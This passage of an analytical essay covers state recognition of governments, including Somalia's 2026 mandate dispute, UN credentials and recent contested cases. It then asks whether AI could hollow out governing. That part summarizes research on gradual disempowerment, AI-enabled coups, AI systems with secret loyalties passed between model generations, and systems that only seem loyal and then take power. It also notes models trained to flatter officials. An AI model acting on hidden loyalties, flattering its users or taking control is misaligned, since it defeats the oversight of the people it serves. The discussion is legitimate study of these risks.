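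The president's right to office has since come into dispute, adding to the government's problem of control. In March 2026 the Somali parliament approved a new constitution that extended its own term and the president's from four years to five. Mohamud had returned to the presidency in 2022, and his original four-year term ended on 15 May. British and American diplomats tried and failed to broker a deal with the opposition, according to Topky's *Somálska vláda vyhlásila prechodné obdobie*, which cites an AFP dispatch. Mohamud said he would stay until May 2027. The main opposition alliance began calling him an "ex-president", according to Infobae's *El presidente anuncia la extensión de su mandato hasta 2027* (2026).

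He nevertheless addressed the General Assembly as Somalia's president on 24 September. Six weeks later the Supreme Court ruled against him. According to the Associated Press story *Somalia's top court rules president's term extension is unlawful, deepening power struggle* (ABC News, 2026), the judges held that the longer term did not apply to people already in office and that his mandate had expired. They ordered elections within 90 days and restricted the government to routine administration until then. Mohamud had dismissed the chief justice the day before, and the judges ruled the dismissal unconstitutional.

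Pavlopoulos's rule would require other states to ask who has a valid claim under the constitution, and unusually, a national court has answered part of that question. But the ruling would be hard to enforce. Rival forces had already fought in Mogadishu, and a week earlier the UN had closed the political mission that used to mediate between them. Al-Shabaab still controlled large rural areas, and Uganda planned to withdraw its remaining troops by the end of 2027. The judges also did not name a replacement president, so a foreign government that accepted their ruling and stopped treating Mohamud as president would have to decide for itself whom to deal with.

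## Whom other states recognize when control and title part

Landau-Wells (2018), in *High Stakes and Low Bars*, tracked recognition through 61 civil wars and found that other states usually accept whoever holds the capital city. A foreign ministry deciding whether to keep dealing with Mohamud could consult this record. Lawyers usually argue from a few famous cases instead, which lets each side pick the ones that suit it.

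### Sixty-one wars for control of a state

The wars began between 1945 and 2014, and in each, rebels tried to take over a whole country. Landau-Wells left out wars of secession because recognizing a new state is hard to separate from recognizing its government. She also left out coups and popular revolutions, so the overthrow of Aristide in Haiti is not in her data.

She counted one government as recognizing another only if it had said so publicly or taken a step that amounts to recognition, such as opening formal diplomatic relations. She excluded statements calling a rebel group the representative of its people because they carry no legal weight. For the UN, she used the yearly reports on delegates' credentials and noted who had protested. She was fairly confident of the UN record but warned that she might have missed some recognitions by individual governments.

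Landau-Wells tested two explanations. One is that governments use recognition to gain something, such as a friendly regime or access to oil. In that case, a rebel group's foreign allies would recognize it as soon as they had something to gain and there was little risk that the rebels would lose. The other is that governments follow a simple rule and recognize whoever holds the capital. Allies would then wait for the capital to fall, even if they could gain more by acting sooner.

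In three-quarters of the wars, the incumbent stayed in power or the two sides settled, and no other state recognized the rebels as the government. The remaining wars produced 18 transfers of power outside the constitution. In 16 of the 18, another state recognized the rebels before they had won the war, and in 13 they also had the country's UN seat by then. After early recognition, the war lasted a median of 6.8 more years.

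This counts against the view that states follow Lauterpacht's control test in practice. But the figures probably understate how much the new governments controlled, because Landau-Wells counted a war as over only when battle deaths had fallen below 100 and stayed there for two years. A government could hold most of a country for a long time while a rebellion in a remote province kept the war from counting as over. Some of the 16 may therefore have passed Pavlopoulos's version of the control test well before the fighting ended.

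Control of the capital explains when allies recognize rebels better than the prospect of gain does. Landau-Wells found 11 early recognitions outside the wars she studied in detail, and in nine of them the rebels already held the capital. The median ally recognized the rebels two days after the city fell. In 14 of these wars, rebels with active foreign allies controlled oil or other natural resources, so the prospect of gain should have mattered most there. Allies recognized the rebels early in only two of the 14, and both times they waited until the rebels held the capital.

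Angola is the clearest comparison, because two rival governments declared themselves on the day it became independent, 11 November 1975. The MPLA, a communist movement backed by the Soviet Union and Cuba, held the capital, Luanda, and a belt of land running inland. Its two rivals, the FNLA and UNITA, jointly held the southern half of the country and named Huambo as their capital. In June the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, had told President Ford that "whoever has the capital has a claim on international support". But just before independence he had American embassies argue against recognizing the MPLA because it controlled only a minority of the people and territory.

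A dozen states recognized the MPLA within two days. No state recognized its rivals, not even the United States and the other countries that were arming them. Britain, Canada and France did not recognize the MPLA until February 1976, after UNITA had lost Huambo, so they may have considered the course of the war as well as who held the capital.

In Chad, a government needed little more than control of the capital to be recognized. Hissène Habré's forces took N'Djamena in June 1982. Nigeria and Guinea recognized him within days and the United States did so later that month, although he never controlled the whole country. In 1990 the forces of another rebel, Idriss Déby, crossed 600 miles in two days and took the city, and France was treating him as head of state within days.

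Landau-Wells thinks governments like to recognize whoever holds the capital because that rule is easy to apply. The UN needs daily contact with somebody from every member state, and outsiders can see who holds the presidential palace more easily than they can measure control of the countryside. In her earlier study of four African wars, she put more weight on symbolism and on a long military tradition of treating the capital as a stand-in for the state.

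The rule also encourages both sides to fight over the capital without giving them a reason to preserve it. Rebels contested the capital in 18 or 19 of the wars (the 2018 article gives both figures). In 12 of these wars, the fighting wrecked more than half of the city's infrastructure, drove out most of its people, or did both. Two battles for N'Djamena, in 1979 and 1980, drove about 100,000 of its 200,000 inhabitants into Cameroon.

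Some governments recognized rebels before the capital fell. Italy recognized Libya's rebel council in April 2011, more than four months before the assault on Tripoli, and France and the United States had followed by July. They could then hand over frozen Libyan assets worth billions of dollars while the war continued. But most states waited until late August, when 30 recognized the council within 12 days as the rebels took Tripoli. In Cambodia, the Soviet Union and India recognized the Khmer Rouge's side in the two or three weeks before Phnom Penh fell in April 1975, which suggests that states can grant recognition once a capital is about to fall.

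The two-day median may also partly reflect when rebels choose to proclaim a government. They have good reason to do so once they have a capital to govern from. China's Communists captured the Nationalist capital, Nanjing, in April 1949 but sought recognition only in October, after proclaiming a government based in Beijing that other states could hardly have recognized earlier.

### Incumbents who lost the capital

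A government that lost its capital usually lost its UN seat as well. Outside her detailed case studies, Landau-Wells found 11 cases in which rebels had gained an ally's recognition, and in eight of them the rebels also took the seat. In the case studies, Lon Nol in Cambodia, Habré in Chad and Qaddafi in Libya had all lost the seat by the next regular session of the General Assembly.

The ousted government kept its country's UN seat in three cases. The Nationalists held China's seat from Taiwan until 1971. The Khmer Rouge kept Cambodia's after Vietnam drove them out of Phnom Penh in 1979. President Burhanuddin Rabbani's government kept Afghanistan's after the Taliban took Kabul in 1996. Pakistan pointed out that the Taliban held the capital and almost two-thirds of the country. Rebels elsewhere had been recognized with less, but only Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates joined Pakistan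 in recognizing the Taliban.

The new rulers in these three countries had opponents who could block their recognition. Landau-Wells attributes the delay in recognizing China's new government mainly to the United States, and finds a broad international consensus against the new rulers of the other two countries. Whether an incumbent stays recognized after losing its capital therefore seems to depend on how other states see its rival.

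A government that holds its capital can keep international recognition even after losing most of the country. In 1973 Prince Sihanouk, who had allied himself with the Khmer Rouge after Lon Nol overthrew him, claimed Cambodia's UN seat. He told the General Assembly that Khmer Rouge forces controlled 80 percent of the country's territory and 90 percent of its people, but admitted that Lon Nol still held Phnom Penh. The Assembly postponed a decision, and Lon Nol's delegates kept the seat.

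Landau-Wells excluded governments that outsiders had put together at peace conferences. Among those excluded, Somalia's Transitional National Government would have counted against the capital rule because it gained the UN seat while holding little of Mogadishu, while Liberia's interim government, based in Monrovia, would have supported the rule.

### How the UN accepts a delegate

The General Assembly reviews every delegation's credentials at each yearly session, in four steps:

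1. A country's head of state, head of government or foreign minister signs a document naming its delegates.
2. A committee of nine member states examines the documents. Six of the members rotate. The other three are in practice the United States, Russia and China, although no rule reserves a place for them.
3. The committee recommends which credentials the Assembly should accept. It decides by majority and nobody has a veto, but a member that disagrees can put its objection on record.
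4. The Assembly votes on the committee's report. As of 2018 it had never rejected one.

The first step is straightforward only when everyone agrees who the head of state or foreign minister is. In 2021 the committee received rival letters for Myanmar and Afghanistan, according to its report to the United Nations. For each country, one letter came from the foreign ministry, which the new rulers controlled, and the other from the ambassador already in New York. The committee has no rule for choosing between such letters. When two governments claimed China's seat in 1950, the Assembly said only that members should consider such disputes in light of the Charter's purposes and principles.

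The committee often defers its decision, which normally helps the sitting delegate. According to the encyclopedia article *United Nations Credentials Committee*, delegates whose credentials someone has challenged keep all their rights unless the General Assembly revokes them. If the Assembly postpones the question, the sitting delegate can therefore go on speaking and voting.

The members also need to agree on what a deferral means. Michelle Nichols of Reuters reported in 2021 that diplomats expected the committee to defer on the understanding that the current ambassadors would stay. The committee's chair, Sweden's ambassador, confirmed the deferral but would not say what it meant for the ambassadors. The committee also deferred in 1997, after Hun Sen ousted his co-prime minister in Cambodia, but Cambodia's seat stayed empty for that session.

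Landau-Wells would like the UN to leave seats empty more often. At present one side in a war can count on getting or keeping the seat. If both sides could be denied it, member states could set conditions, for example by refusing to seat anyone whose forces deliberately attack civilians. The committee has considered empty seats several times but has almost never agreed to one.

Deferring a decision is easier for everyone than making one. China and Russia support Myanmar's military-backed government, and both sit on the committee with the United States. By postponing the matter, all three avoid a vote that one side would lose. This is a guess about their motives, but it would explain why the Assembly approved the 2021 deferrals without a vote, as UN News' *General Assembly defers decision on Afghanistan and Myanmar seats* records. Cyprus Mail's *U.N. shelves bid by Afghan Taliban, Myanmar junta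 for representation* (2022) reports that the Assembly did the same a year later, when the committee also put off a decision on rival claims to Libya's seat.

### Five recent disputes

The capital rule fits some of the best-known recent disputes less well. Of the authorities in the table, only Haiti's still govern from their capital, and they control little of it.

| Claimant | Territory it holds or held | Capital | UN seat | Main recognizers | Latest position, or how recognition ended |
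|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan's former republic | None since August 2021 | The Taliban hold Kabul | The republic's diplomats | Few states still deal with it as a government, but only Russia recognizes the Taliban | Its diplomats still had the seat in November 2026 |
| Myanmar's delegate from before the coup | None of his own; groups fighting the army hold much of the countryside | The army holds Naypyidaw | The delegate, Kyaw Moe Tun | Hardly any state formally recognizes the shadow government he supports; China and Russia back the army | The UN deferred its decision again in December 2026 |
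| Yemen's recognized government | Aden and much of the south and east | The Houthis hold Sanaa | The recognized government | Almost all states; Iran has accepted a Houthi ambassador | It remained the recognized government in 2026 |
| Haiti's transitional authorities | Limited areas, with gangs strong in and around the capital | Gangs hold most of Port-au-Prince | The transitional authorities | Other states generally, since there is no rival government | They remained the recognized government in 2026 |
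| Venezuela's Juan Guaidó, 2019–2023 | None | Nicolás Maduro held Caracas | Maduro's government | More than 50 states at the peak, including the United States and Britain | Opposition legislators abolished his interim government from January 2023 |

**Afghanistan.** The Taliban have held Kabul and practically the whole country since August 2021, which meets any version of the control test. They asked for the UN seat within weeks. TRT World's *Afghanistan, Myanmar won't be let into UN for now* reported that they nominated their spokesman Suhail Shaheen as ambassador, while the fallen republic's ambassador, Ghulam Isaczai, asked to stay. Naseer Ahmad Faiq, another of the republic's diplomats, has led Afghanistan's UN mission since December 2021, according to Khaama Press' *Afghanistan Marks 80 Years of UN Membership*.

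Faiq has no working government behind him, but Afghanistan still takes part in UN business. In June 2026, the Egyptian outlet Shorouk News reported that the General Assembly had elected Afghanistan a vice-president of its 81st session. But Faiq did not speak when Afghanistan's turn came in the annual debate that September, saying he was at another UN event. It was the sixth year in a row without an Afghan speech, according to Khaama Press' *Afghanistan Absent From UN General Assembly Podium for Sixth Consecutive Year*.

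The republic's title explains part of this, but nobody leads a government that could take office under its constitution. Other states' objections to the Taliban explain more. According to VOA's *Afghanistan marks 80 years at U.N. as Taliban are denied country’s seat*, these states have linked recognition to human rights, an inclusive government and action against terrorism. Several keep working relations with the Taliban anyway, as Krasner would expect.

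Aung San Suu Kyi's elected government in Myanmar appointed Kyaw Moe Tun as UN envoy before the army overthrew it in February 2021. He opposed the coup and has spoken for Myanmar at the UN ever since. The army wants to replace him with Aung Thurein, a former colonel. In September 2026 the military-backed government said Kyaw Moe Tun was occupying the office illegitimately, according to The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar says UN envoy illegitimate ahead of credentials decision* (2026). It also announced that it had revoked his status.

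Kyaw Moe Tun still kept Myanmar's seat at the United Nations. DVB's *Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun retains Myanmar’s seat at the United Nations* (2026) reported on 3 December that the committee had deferred its decision on the rival claims. DVB's Burmese-language coverage dated the committee's action to 18 November and said that the members had not voted.

Kyaw Moe Tun's supporters described the outcome as more than a deferral. Burma Campaign UK's *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026) welcomed a decision to "retain the credentials" of the ambassador, and Radio Free Asia reported in a Burmese headline that the UN still recognized him. If DVB is right that the committee deferred its decision, the UN has not ruled that his credentials are valid and could still seat the army's nominee.

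Of the five cases, Myanmar best supports the view that lawful title matters, because the delegate of an elected government is still in place almost six years after a coup. But the committee left the delegate in place by not deciding, and China and Russia accepted this. They would have been unlikely to do so if it had meant endorsing the ousted government's title.

**Yemen.** The Houthis, a rebel movement from the north, took Sanaa in September 2014 and have held it since, along with the north-western areas where most Yemenis live. Despite the Houthis' control of the capital, other states continued to recognize President Hadi, and when he handed his powers to an eight-member council in 2022, they accepted the council. Hadi announced the transfer in Riyadh, without an election or any constitutional provision for it.

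Title therefore explains the early recognition of Yemen's government better than its recognition in later years. The later recognition rests partly on the government's usefulness to other states. Saudi Arabia intervened in 2015 at Hadi's request and has needed a Yemeni government to justify its presence. The council has had trouble holding even its own side together. In December 2025, southern separatists who belonged to it seized much of the east, and Saudi-backed forces drove them back the next month. Other states kept dealing with the council throughout.

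Since President Jovenel Moïse's assassination in July 2021, Haiti has had no elected president, and its government has controlled little of the capital. Two men claimed to be prime minister after the killing. A group of ambassadors and international envoys publicly urged one of them, Ariel Henry, to form a government, and his rival stepped aside within days. The last elected senators' terms ended in January 2023. In 2024, gangs closed the airport while Henry was abroad. He agreed to resign, and Haitian parties set up a transitional council with help from Caribbean governments. The council's mandate expired in February 2026, leaving Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé to govern alone.

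The UN estimated in 2025 that gangs controlled up to 90 percent of Port-au-Prince. Yet each successive set of Haitian authorities kept the country's UN seat, its embassies and the power to consent to foreign police and troops. Neither control nor title easily explains this, since the authorities had lost most of the capital and nobody in office had won an election. Other states needed a Haitian authority to deal with, and the existing one had no rival because the gangs brought down a prime minister but did not set up a government of their own.

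Juan Guaidó, the head of Venezuela's National Assembly, claimed the presidency in January 2019. More than 50 governments accepted his claim, though he never governed any territory. The Organization of American States accepted his envoy, but Nicolás Maduro's delegates kept the UN seat. Guaidó and Maduro also fought in London over gold worth almost $2 billion at the Bank of England. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that judges had to follow the British government's recognition of Guaidó, but he did not get the gold.

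Foreign governments that backed Guaidó recognized him for his legal title, although Maduro controlled the country, and some evidently hoped recognition would help bring Maduro down. Maduro kept the army and the capital, and his government kept Venezuela's UN seat. In December 2022, opposition legislators voted to abolish the interim government, and the United States stopped calling Guaidó president, though it still did not recognize Maduro.

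### What has ended recognition

In most of these cases, a government lost recognition because other states accepted another government instead. Lon Nol, Habré and Qaddafi lost it to rebels who took the capital, and the exiled Polish government lost British and American recognition to a rival in Warsaw. The Nationalists in Taiwan kept China's UN seat for 22 years, but they too lost it when enough states decided to accept Beijing.

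To gain recognition, a rival government must be acceptable to other states. The Houthis hold Sanaa and the Taliban hold Kabul, but neither has taken over its country's UN seat. Control of the capital is still a good guide to which side other states recognize in most civil wars, as Landau-Wells's count shows, but it is less reliable when many governments object to the winner.

Guaidó, by contrast, lost recognition because his own colleagues withdrew the claim on which it rested, not because a new rival had appeared. Maduro had been his rival all along. Several EU governments had already stopped calling Guaidó interim president in 2021, after the legislature's original term ran out.

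Governments have rarely lost recognition through incapacity alone. Landau-Wells's data cannot settle this, because every war in them involved rebels who wanted to govern. Haiti is better evidence, because its authorities had very little control and no rival for office, yet kept their recognition.

Somalia in 1991 is the closest case to an exception, because it lost its recognized government even though no rival had won. But Barre had fled, leaving the office empty rather than in the hands of weak officials.

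## Whether AI could take over governing while officials stay in office

Ministers who merely signed what AI systems had decided would look much as they had before, so their loss of control would be harder to notice than Barre's flight in 1991 or the gangs in Port-au-Prince. Some recent writers think governments could drift into this position without a coup or anyone planning it. So far the idea rests mostly on argument and historical comparison, because no government has come close to it.

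### Why governments might need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is a major source of the argument that AI could gradually displace people from government. The title refers to the slow loss of human influence over economies, cultures and states as AI replaces human work and judgment. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, as long as companies, armies and ministries keep finding AI cheaper or better than people.

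They think governments serve their people partly because of elections, but perhaps more because governments cannot function without people to pay taxes, staff the police and run the offices.

A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. If AI systems did most of the work, it could tax the profits from AI instead and would lose less by neglecting its people. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which depend on oil or other outside income. Rulers of these states can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics.

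Soldiers and police restrain a government because they can refuse orders. They can also overthrow a government that harms the population they come from, or stand aside while others do it. Autonomous weapons might never refuse orders, and automated surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it grows.

People also write, interpret and enforce the law, and use discretion when they apply it. If AI systems took over much of this work, the law could become so complicated that people would need AI to understand it.

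Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to adopt AI because they fear falling behind other states and they want lower costs and more control. Human officials can take bribes, build their own followings or object on principle. The African rulers Reno studied feared capable ministries because strongmen could use them as a power base. These rulers would presumably have welcomed a bureaucracy that could not produce a rival.

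In the milder of two scenarios, elections continue and public services may even improve. Politicians still pass laws, but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. Humans "nominally maintain sovereignty" while AI systems do much of the work of implementing the law. Oversight boards survive, but their members may need more AI to understand what they are overseeing. In the harsher scenario, the state pursues its own survival and treats people as a threat or an inconvenience.

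This argument combines citizens' loss of influence over their government with officials' loss of control, but the two do not have to occur together. Taxes and military service give citizens influence, so citizens would be weaker without them, but ministers might not be. The ruler of an oil state can depend very little on his subjects and still make all the important decisions. Only the points about advice, drafting and oversight explain how officials could lose control while keeping their posts, and Kulveit and colleagues treat these briefly.

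Governments that tax wages also still have a large stake in human work. By the paper's own figures, about 60 percent of American GDP goes to pay for labour, a share that has barely changed in more than a century.

### How decisions can move away from the person who signs

In *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), Xuechen Niu of Northern Arizona University separates the right to decide from the practical capacity to govern, much as Oakeshott did. He argues that this capacity can pass to whoever controls which information reaches the ruler, which drafts are ready to sign and how success is measured. The ruler keeps the right to refuse but seldom uses it, because checking a draft takes far more effort than approving it.

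One of his examples comes from the Ming dynasty. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor abolished the office of prime minister so that he would hold all executive power. But he could not deal with all the reports and petitions arriving from the provinces, and a new body, the Grand Secretariat, developed to help. Its secretaries read each document and attached a slip with a proposed reply. Only the emperor could approve the reply or write a different one, but to reject it he had to work through the problem himself. According to the official history of the dynasty, the emperor approved whatever the secretaries proposed.

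Niu takes this as a model of a "human in the loop", the person who must approve what an automated system proposes. The story also provides some evidence against Niu's view. Hongwu got rid of a powerful intermediary by decree, so the right to decide mattered a great deal when an emperor chose to use it. But the workload remained, and it soon made new intermediaries necessary.

Niu finds the same three kinds of control in current AI systems:

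- **Information.** Many systems search a large collection of documents and pass only the few that seem most relevant to the language model that writes the answer. The user doesn't see what the search left out.
- **Drafts.** A language model can produce a fluent, correctly formatted text that is wrong. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an American lawyer filed a brief citing precedents that ChatGPT had made up.
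- **Measures.** Developers train many models on human ratings of their answers. The models can learn to give answers that people like rather than answers that are true, and may tell an official that his preferred policy will work.

Fear of blame adds to the pressure on officials to follow the system's advice. An official who overrules the system and turns out to be wrong has to explain why he ignored it, while one who follows bad advice can point to the system's good record.

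Niu's examples from modern government are the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Australia's Robodebt scheme. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to select benefit claims for fraud checks, and it treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. Case officers could in theory review each file, but they could hardly overcome the presumption of guilt that came with a high score. Robodebt sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, who then had to prove they did not owe the money.

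These cases show that a formal right of review can fail for years. They are weaker evidence that anyone had lost control of the government, because politicians wanted to find fraud and recover money, and the software applied that policy with terrible results. A Dutch parliamentary inquiry and an Australian royal commission eventually exposed what had happened.

### Whether people overrule automated advice

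Niu's theory depends on how often officials reject what a system proposes. He cites experiments by the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues, published in 1999, in which people tended to follow automated advice even when they had evidence against it. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found in a 2010 review that people monitor a system less closely once they rely on it. Niu considers this sensible when the system rarely fails, since people have other things to attend to.

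This evidence is indirect because it predates modern language models and concerns operators supervising automated systems, not ministers. Ministers can ask a rival department for its view and may have political reasons to distrust a draft, but they also deal with many more subjects than operators do and know less about each. Researchers could test the theory more directly by giving officials AI drafts with planted errors and varying how much time they had and how easily they could reach the original files.

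Niu cites a 2024 study in which commercial legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers to roughly 17 to 33 percent of questions, although some of their makers claimed to have eliminated the problem. An official who rarely checked a tool like that would soon sign something wrong. But frequent mistakes give people a reason to keep checking, so the risk Niu describes might increase as the systems improve.

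### What the record of AI failures shows

Niu also tested part of his theory on data from ten advanced industrial democracies between 2016 and 2024. If digital administrations absorb their own failures, the public should hear about fewer of them. For each country and year, he recorded whether the AI Incident Database, a catalogue based on news reports and other public sources, listed any AI failure. He then compared this with the country's score the year before on a UN index of online public services. He compared each country with itself over time and allowed for a general trend.

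Incidents were less likely to appear in the database after a country's score had risen. A rise of 0.1 on the index, which runs from 0 to 1, went with a drop of about ten percentage points in the chance of any recorded incident (coefficient −1.004, standard error 0.498). With only 80 observations, the result was significant at the 10 percent level but not at the usual 5 percent.

A second method, a conditional logit model, gave a coefficient of −6.337, significant at the 5 percent level. But the model can use only countries that had incidents in some years and none in others, which left six countries and 48 observations. Niu found no clear link between online services and the number of incidents per inhabitant.

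These results cannot show whether governments had fewer failures or hid them. Niu acknowledges that either would leave a clean public record, and points out that the Netherlands and Australia scored very well for digital government while their scandals were building up. But he could pick those countries only because the scandals eventually came out, so we can't use them to estimate how often a clean record means that things are going well.

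The data also correspond only roughly to the theory's concepts. The UN index measures online services, and a government can have excellent ones without using AI to draft its decisions. The database covers failures by private companies as well as governments. Niu calls the exercise a "plausibility probe", which seems a fair description.

### Seizing power with AI

A small group might also use AI to take power deliberately. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. A leader who replaced them with AI systems loyal only to him would no longer need their cooperation. In one scenario, a popular president puts AI systems throughout the executive branch and has them prioritize his directives, with minimal checks on whether these are legal.

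Forethought, a research organization, identifies two other dangers. The first is that developers could build AI systems with secret loyalties. For example, the head of an AI company might have his systems make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation could pass on that loyalty until an army bought one of the systems. The second is that a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, break into military networks or plan a takeover.

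A successful coup of this kind would leave someone in charge. A president with an obedient AI bureaucracy would control his government's decisions more completely than any previous ruler, so his government would not have lost effective control, however illegitimate it was. Kulveit and colleagues describe almost the opposite problem, in which people lose influence without anyone taking it from them.

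AI systems with secret loyalties come closer to the hollowed-out case. If the systems preparing a minister's decisions served a company executive or a foreign power, the minister would resemble the head of a puppet government, possibly without knowing it. Forethought also considers leaders who stage a coup with AI systems that only seem loyal. Those leaders might rule for a while and then lose power to the systems.

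### Albania's AI minister

The best-known attempt to give an AI system public office is in Albania. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella, an AI system depicted as a woman in traditional dress, would join his cabinet. According to the Greek news site Reporter.gr, he said Diella would manage and award all public tenders and make them free of corruption. Diella had begun as a chatbot that helped people use e-Albania, the government's online services portal.

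Parliament approved the cabinet on 18 September 2025, and Diella became minister of state for artificial intelligence. AKSHI, the state's information technology agency, runs Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* reports that the post had no ministry building, staff or budget of its own. The government never named a person legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition Democratic Party took that question to the Constitutional Court.

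The government soon qualified Rama's promise. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* noted that officials did not intend to leave procurement to Diella alone. A year after the appointment, journalists from the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network still could not find out what Diella did in public tenders. The head of the procurement agency told them that the project was "still in development" and that its technical specifications had only just been drafted, so human officials were presumably still choosing the winners.

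Diella seems to have worked mostly as a chatbot, and procurement was still a new task. Kalemi's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026), written for the public broadcaster, reports that the avatar presented a new model of centralized procurement in a video message on 17 November 2026. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) gives the message's figures of more than three million interactions with users and 160,000 documents with an official electronic seal. An expert in Tirana quoted in ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) called Diella a standard online service with a face and a name.

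Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, when he presented the procurement model. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, it will focus on a range of procurement processes. He promised the process would be "manually auditable", so losing bidders could check every page. In an undated government notice, MIA's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister said she aimed to bring AI into procurement by autumn of the following year.

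Prosecutors suspect AKSHI's managers of rigging tenders worth tens of millions of euros for a criminal group, and the agency's director is under house arrest. El País found no sign that anyone had used Diella for this. But Diella depends on the people who build it and supply its data, as 24 Orë's *OCCRP* points out. If Diella did award contracts, AKSHI's staff might have more say over them than Rama.

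Diella has a title but very little power, so it is almost the reverse of a hollowed-out government and unlike the powerful systems without titles that Niu is worried about.

### The United Arab Emirates' plan

The United Arab Emirates has a much larger programme but has not given any AI system a cabinet post. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026) reported in April that the cabinet wanted AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps towards a goal with limited supervision, to deliver half of government services within two years. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister, wrote that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time". Mondal's *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government sectors* quotes him as saying that it could also run a series of actions "without human intervention".

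Senior members of the existing government are in charge of the programme. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a deputy prime minister, oversees it, and the minister of cabinet affairs leads its task force. Ministries are to adopt the agents in phases, depending on how well they perform.

By the summer, more than 400 ministers and senior officials had met at a retreat in Abu Dhabi, where the government showed early agents for public services, according to The Media Line's *UAE Moves To Put AI Agents at the Center of Government*. Likely uses included permits, document review and help with taxes. In August, over 100 federal officials attended a workshop on using agents in strategy, policy and the assessment of government performance. ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) quoted one official's slogan there, "Human leads, AI enables". Using agents for strategy,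 policy and assessment is closer to Niu's concern than using them to speed up permits, because it affects the advice and measures that ministers use to make decisions.

The cabinet then approved a national strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, on which ministries can build and run their own agents. In late November, *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reported that 17 partners had joined. They include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud (Faisal, 2026, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*).

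The effect of the UAE's target depends on what counts as "half of government operations". In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, the chief information officer of a finance company, said the target was achievable if it covered services that AI merely assists, especially simple ones with many users. He thought questions of trust and accountability still limited fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. An agent that renews thousands of licences would help to meet the target without taking any important decision away from a minister.

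Neither country has published who signs each kind of decision or how often officials reject an AI system's proposals. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether human approval is a real check.

### The case that delegation is not loss of control

Sceptics can reply that governments have always delegated work. Ministers do not read most of their departments' files, and they sign many documents that civil servants wrote. Few people would conclude that a minister has lost control of a department because someone else drafted a regulation. On this view, ministers remain in control as long as they can check the work, replace whoever does it, or stop delegating it.

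A ministry could check a sample of AI decisions, as auditors do with accounts, or have a second system from another company look for errors. Forethought itself recommends that governments buy critical AI systems from several independent suppliers. An AI system may be easier to examine than a human adviser, because a ministry can run it again on the same case with one fact changed.

Replacing the system may also be easier than replacing people, who can be protected by employment contracts and allies in parliament. A government with several suppliers can switch between them. As a last resort, officials can turn the system off and go back to the old procedure.

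The law also still holds people responsible when they use AI. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge punished the lawyer even though he said ChatGPT had written the brief. Officials who expect similar treatment have a good reason to read what they sign. Politicians still decide what they want the systems to achieve, and they can lose an election if the results are bad.

This case is persuasive for the systems that governments use now. Albania could switch off Diella, and e-Albania's users would lose only a chatbot. But the case depends on officials being able to use these powers in practice, which they may not always be. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people will stop training for work they expect AI to do. After ten years, a pensions ministry might have nobody left who could process claims by hand. Its minister could still order the system shut down, but pension payments would then stop.

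The comparison with civil servants also has limits. Human officials disagree, leak documents and resign, so a minister often hears when something is wrong. Thousands of copies of one AI system could all make the same mistake without any of them reporting it. A second supplier's system helps only if it doesn't share the error, which is hard to guarantee when companies train their models in similar ways.

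Some of Niu's proposals would help keep these powers usable. Systems would record which documents they had found but left out, so that an auditor could look for patterns. Officials would have to examine the evidence or write down their reasons before approving a high-risk decision, and each important proposal would come with a counter-argument. Because all of this takes time, he expects organizations to avoid it unless the law or a contract requires it.

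The dispute is therefore partly about facts that people could collect. If a ministry rejects a reasonable share of AI proposals, can explain its reasons and still has staff who could do the work without the system for a month, its minister is delegating. If nobody has rejected a proposal in years and nobody could do the work without the system, the minister's control is mostly formal. No obvious point separates the two, and the minister might not notice the change.

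### How far present systems are from governing

As of the end of 2026, no AI system runs anything close to a whole government. Albania has given a chatbot a ministerial title and plans to use it in procurement. The United Arab Emirates has early AI agents, a platform and a 2028 deadline. In both countries, human leaders chose the programme and can cancel it.

Forethought wrote in April 2025 that the three dangers it described required AI far more capable than the systems of the time. AI has improved a great deal since, so this may not remain true for long. But a government would need more than capable AI. Manish Ranjan, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told Computer Weekly that redesigning workflows, policies and processes was the hardest part of the Emirati plan and would take several years.

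Governments would probably come to depend on AI in some agencies before others. A tax office or a benefits agency, which handles millions of similar cases, could rely on it long before a foreign ministry did. Officials might then have lost practical control of some parts of the state while remaining firmly in control of the rest.

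## Whether states would go on recognizing a government run by AI

No government has yet lost the power to refuse what an AI system proposes, so the example here is an imagined country. Its constitution has not changed for decades, voters elected its president and parliament in the usual way, and the capital is calm. But earlier governments brought in an AI system one ministry at a time, and it now sets the budget, directs the police and drafts every treaty. Ministers sign what it prepares and can no longer overrule it. Payments and police orders go out through the system, and no civil servant knows how to send them any other way. A minister who refused to sign might delay a measure for a few days, until the system found an existing law that allowed it. No foreign state or company controls the system, and it does not claim to be the government.

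The lawyers and political scientists who proposed tests for recognition were thinking of human rivals. What their tests imply for this country is inference.

### What each test implies

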